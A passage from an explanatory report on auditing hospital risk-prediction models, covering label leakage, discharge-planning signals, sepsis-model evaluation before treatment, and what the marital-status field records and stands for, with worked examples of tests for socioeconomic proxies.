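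Such a model would fail on a ward because it has learned from complete records, which don't yet exist when it has to make a prediction. For example, if a patient arrives with abdominal pain, her record on the first day contains only the pain. The codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest appear later, after each has happened.

The palliative-care code involves two of the four problems. As a billing code it is leakage, because the coder adds it after the stay. But if a doctor orders a palliative-care consultation on the second day, a model that runs on the third day can legitimately use the order. Replacing the code with the time-stamped order removes the leakage, but the model's prediction will still repeat the doctor's judgment that the patient may be dying.

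A stranger example is "superficial injury of cornea", the 17th most important code in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient has nothing worse, so the code may indicate a stable patient.

Codes from earlier stays are usually safe to use, and so are diagnoses that doctors entered on a problem list before the moment of prediction. A readmission model also needs a check that the final codes for the current stay exist when it runs. They do not exist yet when the patient leaves. They may exist a week later, but some patients will already have come back by then.

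### Discharge words in surgical notes

A note can pass a timestamp check and still reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery at one academic medical centre. The model's task was to use clinical notes to identify the 438 stays in which the patient went home the day after the operation. Surgeons often write phrases such as "likely home POD1" (postoperative day 1) or "dc" (discharge) on the day of surgery, before the patient leaves.

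The researchers audited the model in four steps:

1. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model already adapted to clinical text, on notes filtered by timestamp but with no words removed.
2. They ranked the words in the training notes with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction.
3. They masked words that ranked highly and also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
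4. They retrained the same model with the same settings on the masked notes, then tested both versions on unmasked notes.

In the first version, discharge words were consistently among the strongest contributors to predictions of next-day discharge, despite the timestamp filter. After masking, the model relied more on descriptions of the patient's condition and recovery. Its calibration improved, and it made fewer overconfident predictions that a patient would go home. However, its AUC did not consistently improve and sometimes fell slightly, and it identified fewer of the patients who did go home the next day.

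The test shows that masking changed what the model learned. But the test notes still contained the discharge words, so the test does not measure how well the model would do before anyone has mentioned discharge. The researchers would have to measure that on notes written before the first mention.

One of Cho and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to mask the right words. In "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the procedure removes only "tomorrow", and the rest still suggests an early discharge. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a model may infer a masked word from its context and that some of the masked language is legitimate clinical planning. Here the surgeon has judged that the patient can probably go home soon if the pain is controlled, and a bed manager would want the model to use that judgment. Cho and colleagues treat such phrases as leakage, but the classification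 above makes them care-process signals, because staff could see them at the time.

The study may have a more ordinary timing problem. Cho and colleagues describe the input as notes from the day of surgery, but their filter applied that limit only to patients who left the next day. For the others, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave several days of notes for a patient who stayed a week. A note about the third day of recovery would then be enough to identify a long stay. A single cutoff for everyone, such as 8 pm on the day of surgery, would prevent this.

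Notes may not be necessary for this task, since models that used only structured data reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95, mostly from procedure codes and demographics. The type of operation plausibly determines much of the length of stay. But procedure codes are also billing codes, so an auditor should check whether they describe the operation the surgeon booked or the one the hospital billed afterwards.

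### How much staff behaviour can predict

Most care-process signals are less explicit than a surgeon's phrase. They consist of which tests, treatments and referrals staff ordered, and when. The 2021 study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, whose models used only administrative data and first-day charges, is an early measure of how far such signals go. Its models predicted long stays as well as death and readmission, and the table sets their AUCs beside the best published figures for full records:

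| Outcome | Administrative data and charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The study separates data that exist because a clinician chose to act from data that describe the patient directly. An unusual test order is the first kind of data, and the test result is the second. For example, doctors order troponin when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can learn to associate the order itself with higher risk. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack, but a model given only the order may still predict high risk, and the doctor may then order more tests to find out why.

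The table does not prove that models with full records rely on staff behaviour. Doctors place orders because of the patient's condition, so orders and measurements contain much of the same information, and a model with both could use either. The gap between the columns is also not an exact measure of how much physiological data adds, partly because the charge models might have only 30 minutes of data for a patient who arrived late in the evening, while the full-record models had 24 hours.

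Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model should outperform predictions based on staff actions alone before anyone claims that it can guide clinicians. An auditor can apply this standard to discharge planning by training a second model only on planning activity, such as whether a referral exists, when it was made and how many case-management notes there are. If that model does nearly as well as the full one, the full model may add little to what staff already know.

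A model trained only on heart-attack patients also predicted those patients' outcomes better than a model trained on everyone. One likely reason is that the same order means different things in different settings. A case-manager referral might be routine after a hip fracture but a sign of serious concern after a minor operation on a 30-year-old.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared the timing of laboratory test orders with the test results, using 272 types of test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later from age, sex and race, plus either the result or the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last such test). Of the 174 tests where either kind of information helped, timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118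 (68%). For 30-day readmission, timing did better in 56 of 70 tests.

Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. The hour of a blood test has no effect on health, but doctors seldom order one at 4 am unless they are worried. Having a cholesterol test, by contrast, was associated with better survival, because doctors usually order them at routine check-ups.

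Agniel and colleagues looked at one type of test at a time, so their figures do not show how much timing would add to a model with hundreds of predictors. Still, given their result, a developer who cleans planning data by deleting the text of a referral but keeping its timestamp may have kept most of the signal. Some newer work, such as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, includes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions.

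### Testing predictions made before staff act

A more direct test is to discard every prediction the model made after staff began to act, then measure the accuracy of the rest. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It is a proprietary tool from the hospital record software company Epic Systems, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. The model updates each patient's score several times an hour.

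The early version of Epic's sepsis model had a label problem: its developers defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63 using a definition closer to Medicare's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later reported a pooled AUC of 0.65 across external evaluations.

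Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the early version in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff had recognised the problem. They then scored each stay by its highest prediction within three different periods:

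| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged stay was about as likely to involve sepsis as any other stay. The middle row shows how researchers usually test such models, using predictions made before the formal onset of sepsis. Those predictions can still come after staff have acted, because in 84.8% of sepsis cases staff acted before the patient met the criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases and also found that, on average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the widely used Sepsis-3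 definition.

Losing clinicians' judgment explains at most part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions also have less data to use. The median number of orders on record was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09, so much of the loss probably comes from predicting earlier. The remaining 0.06 may not measure the contribution of staff judgment. Yang and colleagues warn against this kind of subtraction because moving the cutoff also changes which patients and periods are in the test.

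Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Both findings could be true, because an alert that comes after the first blood test can still speed up antibiotic treatment.

The updated version did much better overall and outperformed the early version at every site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers moved the cutoff to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that order came earlier. In the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the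 four systems.

These results make it unlikely that the updated model only flags cases staff had already recognised, although *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among its inputs. The sepsis label is a weaker point, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. It would therefore have counted any unrecognised case as a patient without sepsis. The model's alerts were also live during the study and could have prompted some of those orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests that this effect was small.

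An auditor can run the same test on a model that predicts discharge or length of stay, using the first visible sign of planning as the cutoff, such as a case-manager referral or a note that names a destination. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other plausible signs, because staff may have been thinking about discharge for hours before they wrote anything down. An automatic referral at admission would be a poor cutoff because it shows no judgment about the individual patient. If the model runs only once per stay, the auditor can report its accuracy separately for patients whose planning had and had not started by then.

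### Why records alone cannot separate the patient from the care

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary hospital records, however many there are, do not in general allow any statistical method to divide a prediction into a part that comes from the patient's illness and a part that comes from the care process. Their main example is laboratory tests, but the argument covers any item whose presence or timing depends on staff decisions, which includes most discharge planning data.

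To separate the information in a lactate result from the information in the decision to order it, an analyst with data from one hospital would need to know what the untested patients' results would have been. Doctors order the test for patients who look ill, so the tested patients are a poor guide to the others. Shahin and colleagues give a small example in which two different assumptions about the untested patients fit every record equally well. Under one, the test and the order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome, and under the other, 0.556. Filling in the missing results with a code such as −1 does not help, because −1 only records that nobody ordered the test.

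Comparing hospitals looks more promising but can also go wrong, as a worked example from the same paper shows. The idea is that illness should work the same way everywhere while practice varies, so a relationship that holds in several hospitals ought to reflect illness. The example uses deliberately simple figures, which the table scales to 1,000 patients per hospital. At both hospitals, a model flags 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others as high-risk, and 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of the others. The only difference is that Hospital B has more patients with sepsis.

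| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 of 340 | 510 of 660 |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 67.6% | 77.3% |

Flagged patients are 9.6 percentage points more likely to die at Hospital B, although sepsis is equally deadly at both. The reason is that a flag means something different at each hospital. At A, 79.4% of flagged patients have sepsis, and at B, 95.5% do. The gap is the difference between these shares multiplied by the effect of sepsis on the death rate:

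(0.955 − 0.794) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.096

Patients without a flag show the same gap, with death rates of 22.7% at A and 32.4% at B.

Now suppose instead that the flag is always right. Hospital A then has 340 patients with sepsis and Hospital B has 660. Care is worse at B, so 77.3% of its patients with sepsis die, against 67.6% at A, and its other patients also do worse. This account produces exactly the same numbers of flags and deaths as the first. But under the first account, moving a patient with sepsis from A to B does not change the chance of death, while under the second it raises that chance by 9.6 points. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but millions more would not show which account is true.

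Agreement between hospitals does not settle the question either. Suppose flagged patients are of two equally common types that the records do not distinguish. At one hospital, half of each type die. At the other, 60% of the first type and 40% of the second die, because its care suits the second type better. Both hospitals report a death rate of 50% among flagged patients, even though their care has different effects. Such an exact balance would be unusual, so agreement is still some evidence, though not proof, that illness works the same way at both. A successful test at a second hospital shows that a model works there, but not why.

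Better measurements can settle which account is right. The most direct is an accurate test that every hospital gives to every patient in the same way, provided it captures everything about the illness that affects the outcome. In the worked example, the test would find sepsis in 30% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B, and patients with sepsis would die at the same rate at both, which would rule out the second account.

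Two imperfect tests can do the same job under stricter conditions. Every patient must have both tests, each test must be equally accurate at both hospitals, and the hospitals must have different shares of ill patients. Among patients with the same true condition, the tests' errors must also be unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The method works because the data provide as many independent proportions as there are unknowns. The six unknowns are the share of ill patients at each hospital and each test's accuracy in ill and in healthy patients. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, which give three independent proportions per hospital, or six in total. After solving for the unknowns, the analyst can calculate the death rates for ill and healthy patients at each hospital from two further equations.

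If neither option is available, a hospital can check a sample of flags against careful chart review. Suppose the model's error rate is the same at both hospitals and for both kinds of patient. A different mix of patients could then explain a gap of at most 2.9 points if the error rate is 2%, and at most 7.5 points if it is 5%. It could explain the observed 9.6 points only if the error rate were about 6.3% or more. A chart review that found an error rate of 2% would therefore point to a real difference between the hospitals.

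Discharge planning is harder to analyze than laboratory testing in one respect. The proof assumes that ordering a test does not change the outcome, but a case-manager referral is meant to change it. Shahin and colleagues note that the problem takes a different form when the decision affects the outcome, and that deliberate changes in practice can supply information that routine records lack. A hospital could give every patient the same walking test on the second day, so that the model has at least one measure of frailty that does not depend on staff concern. To learn how referrals affect readmissions, it could introduce automatic referral one ward at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have started with wards still waiting.

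## Marital status: what the field measures and what it stands for

Marital status is easier to trace than discharge planning but harder to interpret. A widowed patient may be more likely to return to hospital because she has nobody at home, is 84, or lives on one pension. The auditor has to find out what the field contains in the dataset, then which explanations fit the evidence.

### What the codes mean

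An unmarried woman who lives with her long-term male partner is single under the legal definition in the NHS Data Dictionary, but an Australian hospital should record a de facto marriage. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Person—marital status, code N* (2005) recommends asking whether the person usually lives with a partner in a registered or de facto marriage, and the 2022 version keeps this definition. Kentucky's cancer registry would count her as married, because its coding rule, KCR's *Marital Status at Diagnosis*, treats a man and a woman who live together in a long-term relationship as a common-law marriage. If her partner were a woman, the registry would use a separate code for domestic partners, which it introduced for cases diagnosed from 2011.

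A patient coded as "married" may live alone. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' category for registered marriage includes people whose spouse usually lives elsewhere. A patient whose husband has moved into a nursing home is still legally married.

Codes also change over time. Until October 2006, one NHS code covered both married and separated people, so a dataset that spans that date may mix two definitions. ACHI warns in its Arkansas dictionary entry that the field contains some values with no available definition. According to NAACCR's *Data Standards and Data Dictionary*, US cancer registries record marital status at the diagnosis of each tumour, so a patient with two tumours can have two statuses.

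Whether marital status is recorded at all can be informative. Under an older entry in the NHS Data Dictionary, hospitals were to leave marital status out of the data they sent to commissioners, except for psychiatric patients. Australia's national dataset on admitted patients similarly required the field only for specialised mental health care. In such data, a model could associate a recorded marital status with longer stays simply because the field is filled in for psychiatric patients.

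### Missing and outdated entries

Many records have no marital status. *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care* (Axson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined general-practice records for 16.9 million patients registered at the time of the 2021–22 censuses. Only 25.4% of those aged 16 and over had a recorded legal partnership status. An earlier study of patients aged 65 and over, *Identifying social factors amongst older individuals in linked electronic health records*, found a marital status for 27.2% and a measure of area deprivation for about 82%.

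Where a status was on record, the mix differed from the census:

| Legal status | Share of patients with a recorded status | Share in the UK census |
|---|---|---|
| Never married | 42.2% | 37.9% |
| Married or in a civil partnership | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Separated | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Divorced | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Widowed | 4.7% | 6.2% |

Axson and colleagues caution that too much data is missing to test meaningfully how representative the records are. Still, outdated entries would produce this pattern. The researchers used each patient's most recent entry before the census, and that entry could be many years old. Someone who registered as married at 40 may still be listed as married after divorcing or being widowed.

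Hospital staff may also leave an old answer in place when a patient returns. An auditor can check for this in patients with several admissions. If hardly any of those over 80 change from married to widowed in ten years of data, staff are probably not updating the field. Any change from widowed to "never married" also means that at least one entry is wrong.

Few studies compare the field with patients' own answers. *Agreement between questionnaire and medical records on some health and socioeconomic problems* did so for 100 people treated for poisoning. The medical record and the questionnaire agreed on marital status in 96% of cases, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed on family problems in 73% of cases, with a kappa of 0.21. Hospital staff therefore seem to record marital status much more reliably than the difficulties it might indicate.

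However, the records gave a marital status for only 53 of the 100 patients, and it was missing more often for single patients. The questionnaires counted 39 married and 55 single patients, while the records counted 30 and 20. About 35 of the 47 patients without an entry were therefore single, and nine were married. Developers often fill blanks with the most common recorded value. Here that was "married", which would have been wrong for about 38 of the 47. Keeping "unknown" as a separate category avoids this error, although the category may then predict the outcome for reasons other than marital status.

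### Earlier diagnosis and fuller treatment

Some of the largest studies of marriage and health use cancer registries, which record stage, treatment and survival along with marital status. *Assessment of Modifiable Factors for the Association of Marital Status* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,733,906 US adults with one of nine common cancers. It excluded another 263,147 people, 12.3% of the original sample, because their marital status was unknown.

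At diagnosis, 28.7% of married patients had advanced cancer, compared with 35.6% of unmarried patients. Married patients were also more likely to have surgery (70.3% compared with 67.0%). After adjustment for stage, treatment, age, sex, race, insurance and county-level poverty and education, married patients still survived about 36% longer before dying of their cancer. The difference ranged from 10% for lung cancer to 47% for bladder cancer.

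Chen and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between marriage and survival ran through stage and through each treatment. For stage, one regression estimates how marital status relates to the chance of an advanced diagnosis, and a second estimates how marital status and stage together relate to survival. Combining the two gives an estimate of how much longer unmarried patients would live if their cancers were found as early as those of similar married patients. The table lists every pathway that accounted for more than 10% of the link:

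| Cancer | Earlier stage | Surgery | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 11.4% | – | – |
| Colorectal | 10.9% | – | – |
| Endometrial | 12.9% | – | – |
| Melanoma | 12.0% | – | – |
| Lung | – | 52.2% | 37.7% |
| Pancreatic | – | 28.9% | 28.6% |
| Prostate | – | 39.3% | – |

The figures for surgery and chemotherapy come from separate analyses, so they cannot be added. The largest share explained was for surgery in lung cancer, which had the smallest survival gap. Bladder cancer had the largest gap, and no pathway explained more than 10% of it.

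The shares for surgery may also be too high because the analysis did not adjust for patients' other illnesses. Surgeons are less likely to operate on frail patients, who also die sooner. If unmarried patients are frailer on average, some of the apparent benefit of surgery is due to differences in health.

Unmarried patients refuse surgery more often than married patients, but refusals seem too rare to explain most of the gap in surgery rates. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of 925,127 patients in which 0.52% of unmarried patients declined recommended surgery, compared with 0.24% of married patients. That difference of 0.28 percentage points is less than a tenth of the 3.3-point gap in surgery rates, although the two studies covered different patients.

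Doctors may instead offer unmarried patients less treatment. J. DelFattore, whose review of 84 articles is described by the University of Delaware, argues that doctors may use marital status as shorthand for social support without asking unmarried patients anything further. If she is right, the field partly predicts the effect of doctors' assumptions about unmarried patients. A hospital that used the resulting risk scores to ration treatment could again offer these patients less.

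### Support from a spouse

The most common explanation is that spouses help. Ayal Aizer led a 2013 study that found earlier diagnosis, fuller treatment and longer survival among married cancer patients. In Dana-Farber's *Marriage associated with better cancer outcomes, study finds*, he suggested that spouses often come to appointments, make sure patients understand the advice and help them complete treatment. He told CancerNetwork that his team had used marital status as "a surrogate marker for social support". The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it because it measured marriage and not support. DelFattore found that nearly all the articles she reviewed equated marriage with support, although the psychological and sociological studies they cited did not mention marriage or spouses.

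Differences between men and women offer indirect evidence on whether a spouse's practical help matters. *Cohabitation and Mortality Across the Life Course* (Lindmarker, Kolk and Drefahl, 2025) notes in its review of earlier research that a spouse is the most common informal caregiver in old age, usually a wife looking after her husband. If this help matters, marriage should be linked to a larger benefit for men. In the study by Chen and colleagues, married men survived 27% longer than unmarried men, and married women survived 20% longer than unmarried women. Surgery accounted for 26.6% of the link between marriage and survival in men and 11.1% in women.

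The same difference could also have other causes. Wives tend to monitor their husbands' health habits more than husbands monitor theirs, and unmarried men may take more risks. A study that recorded who accompanied each patient, or who was at home after discharge, could distinguish the effect of practical help from these other effects.

### Healthier people may be likelier to marry

Healthy people may also be more likely to marry and to stay married, which researchers call health selection. Social selection is similar, but works through education, income or personality, which affect both health and the chance of finding a partner. Lindmarker and colleagues describe a consensus that selection and protection both contribute, but that how much each contributes is still an open question.

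Selection into and out of marriage can make married people healthier or less healthy as a group. Some research has found that couples facing illness or disability are more likely to separate, which would leave the married group healthier, while other research has found that people in poor health remarry sooner, which would make it less healthy.

Lindmarker and colleagues used Swedish register data on 5,572,011 people from 2012 to 2017. Part of their design compares siblings, so family circumstances they share, such as their parents' income, cannot create a difference between them. This removes some social selection, but not differences between the siblings themselves. If one brother has had epilepsy since childhood and never marries, while the other is healthy and marries, some of the difference in their health will still look like an effect of marriage.

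The study also analysed unmarried people who lived with a partner as a separate category. Those who had never married had about the same mortality as married people when young, but their relative risk rose with age. Among divorced and widowed people living with a new partner, relative risk was highest at younger ages. A field that records only legal status would put never-married people who live with a partner under "single", together with people who live alone. A model that gives "single" the same weight at every age would therefore miss much of this variation.

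Unmarried people who live with a partner also have someone at home, so comparing them with married people helps test the support explanation. In a Finnish study that Lindmarker and colleagues cite, working-age people in unmarried couples had 66% higher mortality than married people. Among those aged 65 and over, mortality was 41% higher for men and 36% higher for women. These differences could come from selection, greater financial security in marriage, or differences in how much partners help each other, but not from simply having a partner at home.

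### Income and insurance

A spouse can bring a second income and, in the United States, sometimes health insurance. In Chen and colleagues' data, 17.4% of unmarried patients had Medicaid and 3.4% were uninsured, compared with 6.1% and 1.6% of married patients.

Gomez, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of marital status and economic resources on survival after cancer*, tested how much economic resources explain the higher death rate among unmarried patients, using data on 783,167 Californians with cancer. Before adjustment for economic resources, unmarried men had a 27% higher death rate than married men, and unmarried women a 19% higher rate than married women. Adjusting for insurance and neighbourhood socioeconomic status lowered these figures to 22% and 15%. These measures therefore explained about a fifth of the excess, and Gomez and colleagues concluded that economic resources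 explain little of it.

Economic resources and marriage may both affect breast cancer survival. In *Prognostic significance of marital status in breast cancer survival*, unmarried women in poorer neighbourhoods had a 60% higher death rate than married women in richer ones, the largest gap among the groups compared.

A neighbourhood measure may also miss much of the difference in income between married and unmarried people, who often live on the same street with very different household incomes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, unmarried patients were nearly three times as likely as married ones to have Medicaid, but the average share of people on low incomes in the patient's county was 33.0% for unmarried patients and 32.0% for married ones.

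Kottler and Cochran (2026), in *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research*, show why adjusting for a proxy can leave bias behind. In a simple version of their model, the remaining bias equals the effect of the unmeasured factor on the outcome multiplied by how much the groups still differ on that factor when the proxy is the same. Their formula is for the effect of a treatment, but the same arithmetic works for marital status.

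Suppose each extra $10,000 of household income lowers the risk of readmission by 0.3 percentage points, and married patients have $30,000 more household income than unmarried patients in the same neighbourhood. After adjustment for neighbourhood, unmarried patients would still have a risk 0.9 points higher, entirely because of income. The California result is good evidence that neighbourhood differences explain little of the gap, but weaker evidence that household income explains little of it.

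### Age and the models in which marital status ranked high

Age is the easiest explanation to check, since almost every hospital record includes it. In *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care*, Le and Ton (2025) used a US telephone survey to train models that predict 13 chronic diseases from 38 personal and lifestyle inputs, which included marital status but not age. They used SHAP, the method from the surgical-notes study, to rank the inputs by their average influence on predictions for 500 people. With age left out, marital status ranked second for arthritis and third for high blood pressure.

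Le and Ton concluded that marital status was mainly an indicator of age. Widowed people are usually older than divorced people, who are usually older than everyone else. High blood pressure affected 63.3% of widowed people, 50.4% of divorced people and 40.1% of the rest, and arthritis affected 56.5%, 44.9% and 31.8%. Employment ranked even higher for most diseases, probably because one of its values was "retired".

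The conclusion is very plausible, but these percentages do not prove it, because they do not compare people of the same age. Retraining the models with exact age would be a better test. If marital status then fell far down the ranking, age would explain most of its influence, but if it stayed near the top, it must also reflect something other than age.

Broad age bands would not be enough for this test. Within a band such as "65 and over", widowed patients are likely to be older than married ones, so the model could still use widowhood to estimate age. "Unmarried" is a poorer guide to age because it combines widowed people with younger people who have never married. In Chen and colleagues' study of cancer patients, the average age was 64.9 for the unmarried and 63.1 for the married.

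Marital status can still contribute when a model includes age. Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 14,263 orthopaedic patients in Florida would have moderate or severe pain the day after surgery (*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*). Their model had an AUC of 0.71. Age was the most important predictor, with a score of 50.2, followed by insurance at 14.5. Marital status scored lower, close to type of surgery, a rating of the patient's general physical condition, and area deprivation.

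An importance score shows how much a model uses a variable, and unrelated variables can have similar scores, so marital status ranking next to area deprivation does not mean that the two measure the same thing. Davoudi and colleagues also tested the model's fairness across seven attributes, including area deprivation and insurance but not marital status.

In the Texas readmission model, widowhood also predicted readmission, even after adjustment for the other predictors. The model included no direct measure of whether the patient lived alone, so the association could reflect differences in support, income or unmeasured frailty.

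Bereavement is unlikely to explain the whole link between marriage and health. The meta-analysis *Marital status and survival in cancer patients* pooled four studies that compared never-married with married patients and found a 22% higher death rate among the never-married, who had not lost a spouse. The results varied widely between studies, so the average may not apply to a particular hospital.

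### Better measurements

For each explanation, an auditor can look for a variable that measures the suspected cause more directly, add it to the model and see what happens to marital status:

| Explanation | Better measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Help at home | Whether the patient lives alone; whether a named person can help after discharge | Marital status adds little once the model includes these, and unmarried patients with a carer do about as well as married ones |
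| Earlier diagnosis and fuller treatment | Severity at diagnosis; treatments that doctors offered and patients accepted | The gap shrinks among patients with equally severe illness and the same treatment |
| Selection by health | Health and disability before marriage or separation | People who later marry are already healthier, and adjusting for this shrinks the gap |
| Income and insurance | Household income; the patient's own insurance | Household income shrinks the gap more than neighbourhood data do |
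| Age | Exact age, in a form that lets risk rise unevenly | Marital status drops down the ranking when age enters the model |

Several of these results could be true at once. A new variable can also reduce the weight on marital status just because the two are correlated, so the test is more convincing when it includes patients for whom the two don't match. For the first explanation, the most useful patients are married people who live alone and unmarried people who have a carer. If the first group does badly and the second does well, help at home is probably what matters.

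A better variable than marital status may not be available. In the UK records that Axson and colleagues examined, 0.43% of patients had any entry about living in a care home and 1.35% had one about providing unpaid care, although 9.2% of people in the census provided it. A hospital that wants to know who lives alone may have to start collecting that information from patients.

The best argument for using marital status as a rough sign of support is that registration staff already collect it, it agreed closely with patients' own answers in the poisoning study, and it is linked with survival in many cancers. An older man whose wife is alive may well have help with medicines and a lift to the clinic. Marital status is less reliable as a sign of support for an older woman whose husband needs care himself, and for anyone supported by a daughter or an unmarried partner.

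The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare takes a similar view in its 2005 standard, which calls marital status an important factor in assessing the support older people need at home. But the standard also says marital status does not adequately capture social support or living arrangements, and that other fields should record these. A hospital could reasonably use the field to decide whom a nurse should phone first. The nurse can then ask each patient who is at home and what help those people can give, and record the answers for the next version of the model.

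## Testing whether a variable stands in for socioeconomic status

Hospitals rarely record a patient's income or education, so an auditor who suspects that marital status stands in for SES has to test this indirectly. Five tests work best in this order: predict SES from the variable and then from all the predictors together, compare outcomes within SES groups, retrain the model without the variable, replace the variable with a direct measure of SES, and draw a causal diagram. Each test can mislead, and invented data can show how because the right answer is known in advance.

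### Two invented hospitals

Two hospitals each have 10,000 patients, of whom 4,000 have low SES. In the low-SES group 60% of patients are unmarried, compared with 30% of the others. The hospitals differ only in who returns within 30 days:

| Patients | Number | Readmitted, proxy hospital | Readmitted, signal hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low SES, unmarried | 2,400 | 480 (20%) | 576 (24%) |
| Low SES, married | 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 224 (14%) |
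| Others, unmarried | 1,800 | 180 (10%) | 252 (14%) |
| Others, married | 4,200 | 420 (10%) | 336 (8%) |
| All unmarried | 4,200 | 660 (15.7%) | 828 (19.7%) |
| All married | 5,800 | 740 (12.8%) | 560 (9.7%) |

At the proxy hospital, married and unmarried patients in the same SES group return at the same rate. Overall, unmarried patients return 1.23 times as often as married ones, because 57% of them have low SES, compared with 28% of married patients. At the signal hospital, unmarried patients return 2.04 times as often overall, and 1.71 and 1.75 times as often within the two SES groups. Marital status there helps predict returns even when SES is known, although the reason could be age or frailty rather than marriage itself.

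### Predicting SES from the predictors

The auditor first needs some patients whose SES is known, such as a random sample who answered a question about household income. At both invented hospitals, marital status alone predicts low SES with an AUC of 0.65. An AUC near 0.5 would have largely ruled out marital status as a proxy, since a variable unrelated to SES cannot stand in for it. But an AUC of 0.65 doesn't settle whether marital status is only a proxy, because the figure is the same whether or not marital status also helps predict health risk independently of SES.

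The auditor then predicts SES from all the predictors together, to find out how much information about SES deleting one field would remove. Suppose both hospitals also have a postcode measure that puts 80% of patients in the right SES group. It predicts low SES with an AUC of 0.80, and adding marital status raises this to 0.85. Deleting marital status would therefore still leave the model with plenty of information about SES.

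Real records contain many more clues, though weaker ones. Razzano (2026) reviewed 17 US studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*. One study used the records of 11,999 adults with several chronic conditions at Kaiser Permanente in California to predict whether they would report food insecurity, financial distress or unstable housing. Its model had an AUC of 0.68. Records this predictive can bring social information into a risk model, but they are a poor substitute for asking patients directly.

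Even data with no social content can help to rebuild a deleted field. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained models on the X-rays that accompany the MIMIC records. The models predicted from the image alone whether a patient had Medicaid (AUC 0.70) and whether they were married (AUC 0.65). Age probably accounts for much of this, since the models could also estimate age from the image. Age alone predicted Medicaid equally well (0.70) and marriage a little less well (0.58).

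A model may contain information about a field without using it, so Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether models use it. They trained models to detect pneumonia on X-rays chosen so that marital status and pneumonia always went together, then tested them on patients in whom the two were unrelated. These models did worse than models trained on data without the artificial link, and the same happened with insurance. The models had partly learned to recognise patients' marital status or insurance without being given either field. A perfect link is an extreme case, but the experiment shows that a model can still use what a column recorded after the column is deleted.

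### Comparing outcomes within SES groups

The second test compares the outcomes of married and unmarried patients with the same SES. With a perfect measure of SES, it gives the right answer at both hospitals. The ratio falls to 1.0 at the proxy hospital and stays above 1.7 at the signal hospital.

No hospital has a perfect measure. Suppose the postcode misclassifies 20% of each SES group at random. At the proxy hospital, the patients it labels as low-SES then include:

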